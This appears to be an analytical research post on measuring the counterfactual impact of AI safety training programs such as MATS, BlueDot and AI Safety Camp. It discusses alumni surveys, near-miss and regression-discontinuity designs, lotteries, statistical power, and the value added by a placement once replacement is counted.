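BlueDot also doesn't know how much of the course these people took. In 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended each session or did the reading, and it used all 342 people it had offered a place as the denominator. Some of the 105 may have attended only a session or two. BlueDot now tracks attendance, so it could check whether people who finish the course enter the field more often than those who drop out. But a difference wouldn't prove that the course worked, because the most motivated participants are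 also the most likely to finish.

Jamie Bernardi, who ran the 2022 course with the person who wrote BlueDot's analysis, was less confident that anyone could make this kind of estimate. Bernardi wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual of which steps they took". This is a fair description of what BlueDot could learn from its own alumni, but it is too pessimistic if it means that no study could find out.

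### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small teams, each with a research mentor, for projects lasting a few weeks. It hired Arb Research to assess its impact. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, expected the camp to contribute most by bringing in researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They tried to count these researchers in two ways.

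Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp and had published something since, not counting their camp project and work that followed from it. They then removed everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people who had plausibly turned toward AI safety because of the camp.

The second count came from a survey of participants in all the camps, about a tenth of whom (24 people) answered. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The table applies each rate to the assessment's assumption of 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000.

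| Who counts as a new researcher | Number | Rate | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% | $2,900–14,400 |
| The same, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 8% | $7,600–37,900 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% | $3,600–18,000 |
| The same, if the camp converted no one who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | $37,000–187,000 |

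Holton and Yagudin considered the 8% figure the most reasonable and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the camp converts 5% to 10% of participants. In their summary, they put the cost per new researcher at $12,000 to $30,000. The lower figure assumes the small budget and the low conversion rate, and the higher figure assumes the large budget and the high rate. They also report the opposite pairings, which give a range of $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, they calculated that a grant for someone to spend a year building AI safety skills costs about $53,000.

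They acknowledge the estimate's main weakness, which is that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. Those whose careers seem to change after it therefore "may not have needed AISC to break into AIS research". Removing experienced researchers does not solve this problem, because a student with no research record may already have been determined to enter the field, and an experienced machine learning researcher may not have considered working on safety until the camp. The first measure also counts publications on AI in general, so some of the 21 may not work on safety.

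Still, Holton and Yagudin did not credit the camp with every success. One participant, Rai Pokorny, went from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team. This would be among the most impressive results on a list of the camp's placements, but they thought the camp had probably mattered less to Pokorny's career than to those of the people they counted. Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading for AI safety already, and was surprised by how many researchers seemed to owe their position to the camp.

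Arb disclosed a conflict of interest. Its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp, and the camp's organizers commented on a draft, although Holton carried out the investigation independently. The assessment presents Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp. He is well placed to know whether the camp mattered to him, but an outside evaluator would probably have picked someone else.

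The two estimates are similar. The people who seem to have changed direction are 6% of those BlueDot admitted (20 people) and 8% of those Arb looked up (eight people). They are a minority of those who entered the field, roughly a fifth at BlueDot and two fifths at the camp. But both teams started from people who succeeded and judged from their earlier records which of them had needed help. If such judgments tend to overstate how many needed it, both estimates are too high, even though they agree.

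### What alumni say caused their success

MATS has not published an estimate of how many people it redirected. Instead, in its 2024 survey, it asked alumni how the program affected particular results, starting with publications. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said the program brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Eight percent said it made their publication much better.

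The 78% can't refer to everyone who answered the survey, because only 68% of them, about 49 people, had published any alignment research. If it refers to those 49, it represents about 38 people. MATS does not say how many of them chose "probably" and how many chose "possibly", which matters because someone who says a paper possibly would not have happened also thinks it might have happened anyway.

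Even when respondents are sure whether they would have produced a publication without MATS, their answer is weak evidence about whether they would have entered AI safety. MATS gave participants a mentor, a stipend and time to do research, so it would be odd if most of their papers had appeared without it. The most common type of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, and 45% of respondents had written one. Someone might never have written their post without MATS but still have joined the same safety team a few months later.

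The survey's answers about jobs bear more directly on whether alumni would have entered AI safety anyway. Among alumni who had got past a first interview, 8% said that MATS contributed nothing to their progress, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had provided credentials that employers could recognize. The alumni who said MATS helped may well be right, but the survey did not ask whether or when they would have found a job in AI safety without it.

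Alumni who founded organizations differed in how much they credited MATS. The founders of Cadenza Labs said that probably no version of it would have existed without MATS. Timaeus, a research organization, answered that the influence was very hard to judge, that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, and that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. PRISM Eval answered that MATS sped it up by more than six months and that possibly no version of it would have existed otherwise. A founder can reasonably be unsure whether MATS sped up the organization or made it possible, but an evaluator who records the answer as redirection will report a much larger effect than one who records it as acceleration.

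A few alumni described effects that a placement rate would not capture. One thought they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this was good. Another came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved. If a program discourages some people who would otherwise have entered the field, an evaluator has to subtract them from the people it brings in.

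MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Thirty-two respondents thought the program had helped them by improving their research or technical skill, 30 by strengthening their resume, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by providing a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter most and that alumni name skills less often. This is true only if the answers about connections and credentials are added together, since skill was the most common single answer. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, that respondents' views on what the program caused are subjective, and that the results should be treated as an upper bound on its impact.

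The case for a large effect also depends mostly on what people say. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal cites surveys by her team at Coefficient Giving and many conversations with people who work on AI risk as evidence that past programs had "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. Respondents have less reason to be polite about a particular program when a funder surveys the whole field than when the program surveys its own alumni. But a survey of people who work in AI safety misses everyone who took the same courses and went back to ordinary jobs, so it can show that many people in the field value a program but not how often the program brings anyone into it.

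Participants' answers are most useful when they concern facts that no outsider can look up, such as whether they had another offer or had decided to give up on AI safety. "I had accepted a job at a bank" is better evidence than "MATS probably made the difference". A program could collect such facts on the application form, before gratitude to the program could bias the answers.

### Redirection and acceleration

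Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims at acceleration. If so, alumni who would have reached the field eventually do not count against it. Kidd still maintained that employers hired many alumni because of MATS, and named Sara Price, now at Anthropic, as one of them. For the rest, Kidd argued that MATS pays less and has less prestige than a full-time job at the UK AISI or at a research group such as Redwood Research, METR or Apollo, so anyone with such an offer would have taken it.

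This argument shows that participants had no better offer when the program began, but not how long they would have waited for one. Someone who would have received an offer two months later loses time by spending three months in a fellowship, unless the fellowship leads to a better job.

To show that a program sped up participants' entry into AI safety, an evaluator needs the date when each participant started their first job in the field and the same dates for comparable people who did not take part. The evaluator should measure the time to that first job from when the program decides on applications, so that it includes time spent in the program. Thomas-Walters pointed out in reply to Kidd that the job start dates are fairly easy to observe. Finding comparable people is harder, and the obvious candidates are rejected applicants who scored close to the admission threshold.

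The follow-up also has to be long. The invented figures below show how many people out of 100 have entered the field by each point.

| Months after the decision | Participants | Comparable people, if the program only accelerates | Comparable people, if it also redirects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| 24 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| 48 | 70 | 70 | 45 |

After a year, participants are ahead by 25 people in both cases, so the two kinds of program can't be told apart. After four years, the lead has either disappeared or become permanent. One commenter on the audit, drawing on experience in global health, suggested following people for three to five years, which is longer than most of these programs have tracked anyone. There is much less evidence on speed. The MATS survey gives authors' own estimates of the months gained for their publications, and BlueDot gives no number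 of months for its 85.

Programs probably affect their strongest participants mainly by getting them into the field sooner. Kidd says that MATS deliberately selects the strongest people in its applicant pool. Another commenter, who has worked with ML4Good, expects that the top three participants in a group of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered a similar argument by noting that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to reach the field without help. A program that selects well will therefore have impressive alumni whose careers it did not redirect.

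The value of an earlier start depends largely on how much longer safety work will matter. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within a few years. Suppose safety work will matter for another *L* years, and a program brings someone's career forward by *g* years. The program gains *g* years of work from that person, compared with *L* years from someone who would never have entered the field otherwise. Bringing a career forward by one year is therefore worth a thirtieth as much as recruiting such a person if *L* is 30, and a third as much if *L* is three.

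The same reasoning applies to BlueDot's 105 people, if all of them are equally able and stay in the field. With three years left, the 85 people BlueDot says it accelerated would each need to have gained eight and a half months to contribute as much extra work as the 20 it redirected. With 30 years left, they would each need to have gained about seven years, which is more than any of them could have gained by 2024.

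## What study could separate the effect of training from the effect of selection?

Rejected applicants make a good comparison group because they wanted the same places at the same time as the participants, and the program already has their scores and contact details. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters suggests using public profiles to check whether each person is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.

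An evaluator can compare participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected, measure how much outcomes jump at the cutoff score for admission, or ask the program to choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery.

### Near-miss applicants

Suppose an evaluator lists the 60 lowest-ranked fellows and the 60 highest-ranked rejected applicants, and looks up everyone's job 18 months later. If 42 of the fellows (70%) and 30 of the rejected applicants (50%) work in AI safety, the program's estimated effect is 20 percentage points. This estimate applies to borderline applicants; the program's best fellows may have gained more or less.

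The estimate is valid if the two groups would have done equally well without the program. This is more plausible if selectors can't reliably rank applicants of similar quality, and some evidence suggests they can't. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On a ten-point scale, the average rating changed by only 0.05, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, so many individual ratings moved by a point or more. The researcher had initially rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

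MATS (2026) found similar noise when it analyzed its own selection process. In three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted admission but not mentor ratings. Mentors rated only the applicants who were admitted, though, and applications would probably predict more if the weakest applicants had ratings too. The evidence supports treating applicants ranked close together as roughly equal, but not applicants as far apart as 60th and 600th.

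Even among applicants ranked close together, the fellows are probably slightly stronger on average, which would make the program look better than it is. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the two groups' publications and jobs before they applied. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* distinguishes applicants who were a good fit but were rejected for lack of space from those who needed more skills first. Only the first kind belong in the comparison. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more people. The waitlisted applicants who never got a place would make a good comparison group.

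The comparison fails if the evaluator can trace fellows more easily than near misses, for example because fellows answer the program's emails. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in should therefore look everyone up the same way. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's proposal warned that a program could run such a study privately and publish it only if the result was favorable. Another comment recommended publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data.

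### The jump at the admission score

A regression discontinuity design corrects for the remaining difference in quality. The evaluator plots outcomes against application scores, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. If *Y* is the outcome (1 for a safety job, 0 otherwise), *S* is the score and *c* is the cutoff, the estimate is:

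jump = lim(*s*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*] − lim(*s*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*]

The first term is the expected outcome as the score approaches the cutoff from above, and the second is the expected outcome as it approaches from below. Suppose 70% of the admitted group and 50% of the rejected group have safety jobs, but the lines reach the cutoff at 66% and 54%. The jump is then 12 points, and the other 8 points of the raw difference arise because people with higher scores do better anyway.

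This design requires every applicant's score, the exact cutoff, the admission decisions and the outcomes. It is valid if, without the program, outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. This assumption can fail if reviewers raise the scores of applicants they favor to get them past the cutoff, or if a second benefit starts at the same score. Warning signs would include an unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff, or a jump at the cutoff in something that happened before the program, such as earlier publications.

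Often the cutoff doesn't fully determine who takes part, because some applicants above it decline and some below it get in. The evaluator then divides the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in participation. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of taking part from 20% to 80%, and the chance of a safety job by 12 percentage points, the effect of taking part is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20 percentage points. This figure applies only to people near the cutoff whose participation depended on which side they were on.

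MATS shows why a suitable cutoff can be hard to find. For summer 2026 it used scores to narrow its applicants to a final stage of about 600. Each research stream, led by one or more mentors, then ranked its own applicants. The score cutoff for the final stage is a poor one to study because streams almost never ranked the lowest scorers who passed it, so passing barely changed a borderline applicant's chance of becoming a fellow. Some applicants also got around the cutoff. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value* describes one group in which eight of the 14 applicants who scored too low to advance still ended up on a stream's ranking. An evaluator would do better to use each stream's ranking and measure each applicant's position relative to the last person to receive an offer.

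### A lottery among qualified applicants

In a lottery, the program first decides which applicants are good enough and then draws names for the places. The evaluator needs a list of everyone in the draw, the result, and each person's later outcome, including for winners who declined. Because chance alone decides who wins, winners and losers should be alike in motivation and ability as well as in what the application form records. Athey and Palikot's study of mentoring in Poland used the same principle.

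The difference between lottery winners' and losers' average outcomes is an estimate of the average effect of being offered a place, across everyone in the draw. The draw can include the strongest applicants if the program is willing to risk losing them. The estimate becomes unreliable if staff admit a favorite who lost, or if the evaluator loses touch with more losers than winners.

One commenter on Thomas-Walters's proposal thought it unfair that the best applicant could miss out through bad luck. Another replied that rankings of good applicants are mostly noise, so a lottery with rules announced in advance might be no less fair. The second commenter also suggested giving applicants who lost the draw a certificate showing that they had qualified. But the certificate might help them find jobs, and the study would then not capture part of the fellowship's value as a credential.

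Some research funders have tried something similar. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, a summary from an institute that studies research funding, describes partial randomization, in which applications just above and just below the usual funding line go into a random draw. The method only works if there are more qualified applicants than places. According to a commenter who has worked with ML4Good, a bootcamp may set a fixed standard, find that 15 people meet it and admit all 15, which leaves no qualified applicants to serve as a comparison group.

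### How many people a study needs

With two groups of equal size, a lottery or simple near-miss comparison needs this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions of each group working in safety jobs. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% risk of detecting an effect that doesn't exist and 80% chance of detecting one that does. Distinguishing 70% from 50% requires 7.85 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90 people per group. Distinguishing 60% from 50% requires about 385 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. An effect like the one in Poland, from 29% to 42%, would require about 210 per group.

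A discontinuity design needs more people than a randomized trial because admission is correlated with score, which makes their effects hard to separate. A World Bank blog gives the multiplier for sample size as 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between score and admission. Schochet (2008), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, calculated a multiplier of 2.75 when scores follow a bell curve and the program admits half of the applicants, and 4 when scores are evenly spread. Scores in a narrow band around a cutoff are roughly evenly spread, so 4 is the better guide for a study of borderline applicants. The multiplier falls to 1.52 if scores follow a bell curve and the program admits 10% of applicants, but that figure depends on fitting one straight line across all applications, from the weakest to the strongest.

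Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, used data from four published studies and found that a regression discontinuity design needed between 9 and 17 times as many people or schools as a randomized trial, mainly because analysts have to restrict the sample to a band around the cutoff.

| Shares in safety jobs | Lottery or simple comparison | Discontinuity, multiplier of 2.75 | Discontinuity, multiplier of 4 | Discontinuity, multiplier of 9 to 17 |
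|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 per group | 250 | 360 | 810–1,530 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 per group | 1,060 | 1,540 | 3,465–6,545 |

Most programs can't reach these numbers alone. If MATS compared all 63 people on its summer 2026 waitlist with its 63 lowest-ranked fellows, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 24 points or more. LASR Labs admits 12 to 16 people at a time and would need at least six cohorts to reach 90 participants, even if it counted every one as borderline.

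A study that is too small may find no significant difference even if the program works well. Suppose a program admits 30 of 60 applicants at random and raises the share who work in safety jobs from 50% to 70%. The study would have only about a 37% chance of detecting the effect. A typical result would be an increase of 20 percentage points, plus or minus 24, and an evaluator should report the whole range instead of concluding that the program failed. Free software such as *rdpower* can calculate the chance of detecting an effect in discontinuity designs, so a program can check whether its study is worth running before collecting any outcomes.

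Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling applicants from several programs. The evaluator would measure each person's position relative to their own program's cutoff and use one definition of success for all of them. Ten programs, each with 40 borderline applicants on either side of its cutoff, would supply 400 people per group. That is enough for a simple comparison to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, but a discontinuity design would need more people.

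If five of those programs raised the chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points and the other five had no effect, the pooled estimate would average out to 10 points, and a donor would not know which five to support. Programs also differ in how selective they are, so being a borderline applicant means something different at each. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* recalled that the camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018; MATS made offers to about 5% in summer 2026. The evaluator would also have to match names across programs, because someone narrowly rejected by one may be a fellow at another.

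### Results from grants, accelerators and conferences

Research grants closely resemble fellowships because panels choose promising people early in their careers. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch program that awarded €250,000 grants to recent PhDs and funded applicants strictly in order of their scores. It compared winners and losers ranked within two places of the funding line. In this group, 26% of winners and 10% of losers later won a mid-career grant, and 28% of winners and 19% of losers became full professors. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding than the losers.

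The winners did not publish more or receive more citations, so the grant seems to have advanced their careers without measurably improving their research. Part of their career advantage arose because 59% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the losers. Bol and colleagues attribute this gap partly to discouragement after losing. If so, some of the difference between winners and losers is harm that the losers would have avoided if the program had not existed. Likewise, if a fellowship discourages the people it rejects, the jump in outcomes at its cutoff would overstate its contribution to the field.

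RoRI repeated the comparison with data from 14 funding programs and again found that early winners did better later, mainly because they applied more often. But the gap was much smaller. Among applicants close to the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later won another grant, a difference that chance could explain. The study also found that losers who applied again had more citations than winners who applied again, but probably only because losers tended not to reapply unless their research was going well. Comparing only people who entered the field would bias an evaluation of AI safety programs in the same way, since people who were narrowly rejected but entered anyway may be unusually able or determined.

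*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) applied a discontinuity design to Start-Up Chile, a government program that gives new companies about $40,000 and shared office space. Of the 3,258 applicants in the data, 616 took part. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than nonparticipants to raise money later, after adjustment for differences such as founders' age and earlier fundraising. But the study found no clear effect on fundraising, size or survival at the cutoff, so the participants' advantage may have come from the program choosing better companies. The program could still have had a sizable effect, because crossing the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. Estimating the effect of participation therefore means dividing the difference at the cutoff by 0.17, which makes the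 margin of error about six times as wide.

Within the program, a smaller school offered monthly guidance, useful contacts and publicity to about a fifth of the companies that competed for a place. Scoring 3.6 or more raised a company's chance of admission by about 52 percentage points. For companies near that score, the researchers estimated that the school raised the chance of securing more funding by 21 percentage points and added roughly one employee. Only 59 companies attended, and removing a single influential company made the funding result statistically insignificant. Leatherbee was on the program's advisory board at the time. The study can't show whether companies benefited from the guidance or from the prestige of being chosen, and a study of a fellowship that combines mentoring with a well-known name would have the same problem.

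In *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024), Fodor and Tidmarsh evaluated an Australian conference for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which AI safety has drawn many people. They surveyed 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees around the time of the conference and again about six months later, and compared how much each group had changed. Of 20 measures of attitudes and behavior, only donations showed a significant difference between the two groups' changes, and they thought this result was probably spurious because some donors give once a year.

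The two groups were very different from the start. Attendees averaged 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for the others. Measuring change removes fixed differences like this, but the groups may already have been changing at different rates. The study was also small. A commenter calculated that it had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on its rating scales and would have needed about 200 people per group for an 80% chance. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest that a larger conference could randomize about 60 borderline applicants. That would make the groups comparable, but the sample would be smaller than in this study.

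### Objections raised in 2026

The commenter who has worked with ML4Good objected that a study at the cutoff doesn't compare a program's top few participants with anyone. Thomas-Walters agreed that the design can't give an average effect for a whole cohort. It can help a funder decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but it is less useful for deciding whether the program should exist. The objection is serious if selectors can identify the top few in advance. The commenter had never seen someone from the bottom tenth of those admitted end up in the top tenth, but one of the two strongest researchers in the ratings Thomas-Walters cites started out "below average". A program could look into this with little effort by checking the admission scores of its most successful alumni.

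Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted that a lottery could work there, because mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want only the best applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that a study of past applicants would not require any mentor to accept someone they had not chosen. This addresses Kidd's concern for near-miss and discontinuity designs, but not for a lottery. MATS could still run a small lottery by asking willing mentors to name two candidates they would be equally happy to accept, then choosing between them at random.

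Kidd also argued that the results would come too late. MATS's most important outcomes, such as new organizations and senior appointments, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. This is a stronger argument against starting a new trial than against studying people who applied in 2023 or 2024, whose first jobs are already on record. But a study that measures outcomes early could mislead, because early differences may not last. *Early-career setback and future career impact* followed scientists who had narrowly won or missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Those who narrowly missed received about $290,000 less per person from the agency over the first five years, but the gap disappeared over the next five.

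Rejected applicants can also enter another program, in which case the study no longer compares training with no training. Suppose that any fellowship raises a participant's chance of getting a safety job by 20 percentage points, and that 30% of narrowly rejected applicants enter an equally good one elsewhere. The measured effect would be 14 points. This is the right figure for a donor deciding whether to fund one more program among many, but it understates the effect of fellowships as a group. To estimate the group effect, the evaluator has to record who joined which program and divide 14 by 0.7, the difference in participation rates between accepted and rejected applicants. This correction works only if the other programs are equally good.

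Applicants gave their information for admissions decisions, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters says a program needs either fresh consent or a documented assessment that its interest in the research is legitimate. The evaluator should also replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. Asking past applicants for consent could bring back the nonresponse bias of an alumni survey. Future application forms could avoid most of this bias by asking for permission before anyone knows the decision. MATS has already analyzed five cohorts of applications with personal details removed, and linked some of them to mentors' ratings and alumni publications. It would mainly need to add the later careers of the people it rejected.

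## What does one placement add once replacement and shared credit are counted?

A lottery or a near-miss comparison can show how much a program raises someone's chance of getting a safety job. But the employer would usually have hired somebody else, so the effect on the field also depends on how good that other person was and what each of them would have done without the job. And if several organizations helped the alumnus get the job, the credit they claim can add up to more than the placement was worth.

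### The placement formula

Let *p*₁ be the chance that someone holds a particular post after going through a program, and *p*₀ the chance that they would hold it without the program. Let *v* be the value of their work in the post, and *r* the value of the replacement's work there. With the program, the post yields *p*₁*v* + (1 − *p*₁)*r* on average, because the replacement does the job whenever the alumnus doesn't. Without the program, it yields *p*₀*v* + (1 − *p*₀)*r*. The difference is:

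value added = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (*v* − *r*)

Suppose that Ines, the invented fellow who left a payments company for a government safety institute, had an 80% chance of getting the job with the fellowship and a 50% chance without it. Her work there is worth 100 units, and the runner-up's would have been worth 80. If the program ignored what would have happened without it, it would credit itself with 0.8 × 100, or 80 units. But the fellowship raised her chance of getting the job by only 30 percentage points, which reduces the credit to 0.3 × 100, or 30 units. Her work is also worth only 20 units more than the runner-up's would have been, which reduces it further to 0.3 × 20, or 6 units.

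In this example the runner-up matters more than Ines's own prospects, but Thomas-Walters found no program that had published anything about *r*. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, *r* is zero and the program added 30 units instead of 6. If the runner-up would have been better than Ines, at 110, the program did harm (−3 units). An employer could pass over a better runner-up if swayed by a well-known fellowship on Ines's resume.

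Both *v* and *r* should be net of the money and staff time the employer spends on the person. *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, an analysis by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, subtracts salary and managers' time, including time spent on hiring. A junior researcher who writes good papers but takes up a day of a senior colleague's week adds less than the value of those papers.

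### Everyone else who moves

The formula leaves out what people do when they don't get the post. Let *a* be the value of the alumnus's work elsewhere, and *b* the value of the replacement's. If the alumnus gets the post, the world has *v* + *b*; if the replacement gets it, the world has *r* + *a*. The full expression is therefore:

value added = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × [(*v* − *r*) + (*b* − *a*)]

The table keeps the same chances of getting the job and the same values in it, and changes only what each person would do otherwise.

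| Ines without the job | The runner-up without the job | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in payments (0) | Takes another safety job (40) | 18 |
| Stays in payments (0) | Takes an ordinary software job (0) | 6 |
| Does independent safety research (30) | Takes another safety job (40) | 9 |
| Takes another safety job (50) | Takes an ordinary software job (0) | −9 |

In the last case, the program caused the placement, and Ines was the better candidate. But she would have done useful safety work anyway, while the runner-up left the field.

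If Ines leaves a safety job to join the institute, her old employer can hire someone else. Suppose she was worth 50 units there and her successor is worth 40. The old employer then loses only 10 units, so *a* should be 10 instead of 50. The successor may also have left a safety job, which someone else then fills, and so on. This vacancy chain ends when an employer leaves a post empty or hires someone from outside the field. If the employer hires from outside, the field gains a worker who may never have heard of the program that started the chain.

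A placement can also add value by filling a post sooner, but this adds much less if somebody else would have done the work in the meantime. Suppose the values above are for one year's work. If the institute would have left the post empty for another six months, placing Ines now adds 50 units, as much as two and a half years of her advantage over the runner-up. But if the runner-up could have started on the same day, getting Ines there six months sooner adds only 10.

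Comparing participants with rejected applicants can miss displacement completely. For example, 20 equally good people might compete for ten jobs, and a program might admit ten of them by lottery. Five people from each group would get jobs without the program, but with it, seven participants and three rejected applicants would. The comparison would show an effect of 40 percentage points, although the number of filled jobs hasn't changed.

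Researchers can detect displacement by varying the share of people who get help in different places. In France, *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013) examined job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labor markets. The researchers randomly set the share of job seekers to be offered help in each market at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose who would be offered it. They could then compare people who got no help in markets where many others did with people in markets where nobody did. After eight months, those assigned to the program were more likely to have found work. But the researchers found that the gains were temporary and came partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help, especially in weak labor markets. Overall, the program seemed to have very little net benefit.

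No equivalent study exists for AI safety, and the field may differ from the French labor market because funders and founders can create jobs when they see good candidates. Expected displacement depends on whether the field is short of jobs or of people to fill them.

### Jobs, candidates and supervisors

The evidence on replacement looks contradictory. *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* (abrahamrowe, 2025) draws on several dozen hiring rounds at about 15 organizations. Each role attracted hundreds or thousands of candidates, but employers were often somewhat or moderately unhappy with the applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organizations or work on recruitment. One organization received 670 applications for one post, and one hiring manager routinely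 found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire.

These facts fit together if employers hire only people above some minimum standard. When none of 670 applicants meets it, the post stays empty, and a program that trains one person to meet it adds the full value of the job. When 20 applicants meet it, the runner-up is probably nearly as good as the winner, so training a 21st adds very little. The number of applications doesn't show which situation an employer is in. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo written for a 2025 meeting of effective altruism organizations, proposes that employers recommend to each other the impressive finalists they didn't hire. That would help only if there are good runners-up.

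Interviews by MATS Research suggest a reason the standard is so high. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the main constraint on technical organizations is a lack of senior people who can supervise others. An organization may have the money for more junior researchers but nobody with time to direct them, so it hires only people who need little direction. Some large organizations had the capacity to supervise more staff but could not get approval to hire them.

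Where a lack of supervision limits hiring, training another junior researcher mostly changes who gets the job. MATS's account of how hard junior researchers are to absorb is more credible because it runs against MATS's interest, as a training program, in showing that the field needs more researchers. Still, Teichman describes the results as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review by Weronika Żurek of about three years of public writing, reaches much the same conclusion. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical research programs in 2026, though the number of different people will be smaller if some complete more than one. Senior researchers who could supervise them are much harder to find. The review relies heavily on what MATS and Ryan Kidd have published, so it isn't independent confirmation. Żurek, who had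 been in the field for four months, points out this dependence and the risk of bias.

### Why the kind of job matters

For junior research posts, *r* is probably close to *v*, and supervision reduces both. Żurek estimates that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so some capable people probably fall just below the cutoff. A program can still add a lot if it teaches participants to work with less supervision, because this raises *v* and frees a senior colleague's time. Organizations told MATS Research that they wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, but expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. If so, training someone only for that kind of work will lose its value.

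Specialist skills can make even a less senior person hard to replace. Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI lab jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills. Żurek also found very few programs that teach these skills to people entering AI safety. For roles putting safety methods into production systems, labs mostly choose their own engineers, who already know those systems. If an outsider takes such a role, the engineer who would otherwise have taken it stays in their old job, so *b* depends on whether that job was in safety, capabilities or something else.

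A senior mentor's value includes the work of the people they supervise. Suppose a mentor's own research is worth 100 units, and their arrival lets an organization employ four junior researchers who each contribute 10 units more than they would elsewhere. The mentor's total contribution is then 140 units. But if the mentor came from another safety group, that group may lose the supervision it had, in which case most of the gain disappears. Bringing in senior people from other fields, or turning existing researchers into mentors, is therefore much more valuable than moving mentors between safety groups. Żurek argues that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, which should widen the pool of candidates.

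Grantmaking posts show the same trade-off. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, according to an estimate Żurek cites, and promising projects go unfunded because these grantmakers lack time. But a grantmaker told Żurek that a senior person who moves into grantmaking usually gives up very valuable work elsewhere. Both *v* and *a* are therefore high in the formula.

In operations, how much one placement adds depends on the specialty. Żurek says organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside AI safety, where replacements are plentiful. Program managers and heads of operations need more knowledge of the field, and few programs train them. An empty senior operations post can stop an organization from growing, so one good hire may let it employ several more researchers. Employers often have to choose between junior candidates who share their aims and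 senior ones who don't.

Employers may be causing some of this shortage themselves. A commenter on the review pointed out that environmental, labor and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people with experience building organizations. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, three organizations said they found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field. If suitable people exist but employers overlook them, better searching would help more than training. Prejudice isn't the only cause of the shortage, though, since one organization found that candidates with impressive operations resumes did surprisingly badly in work trials.

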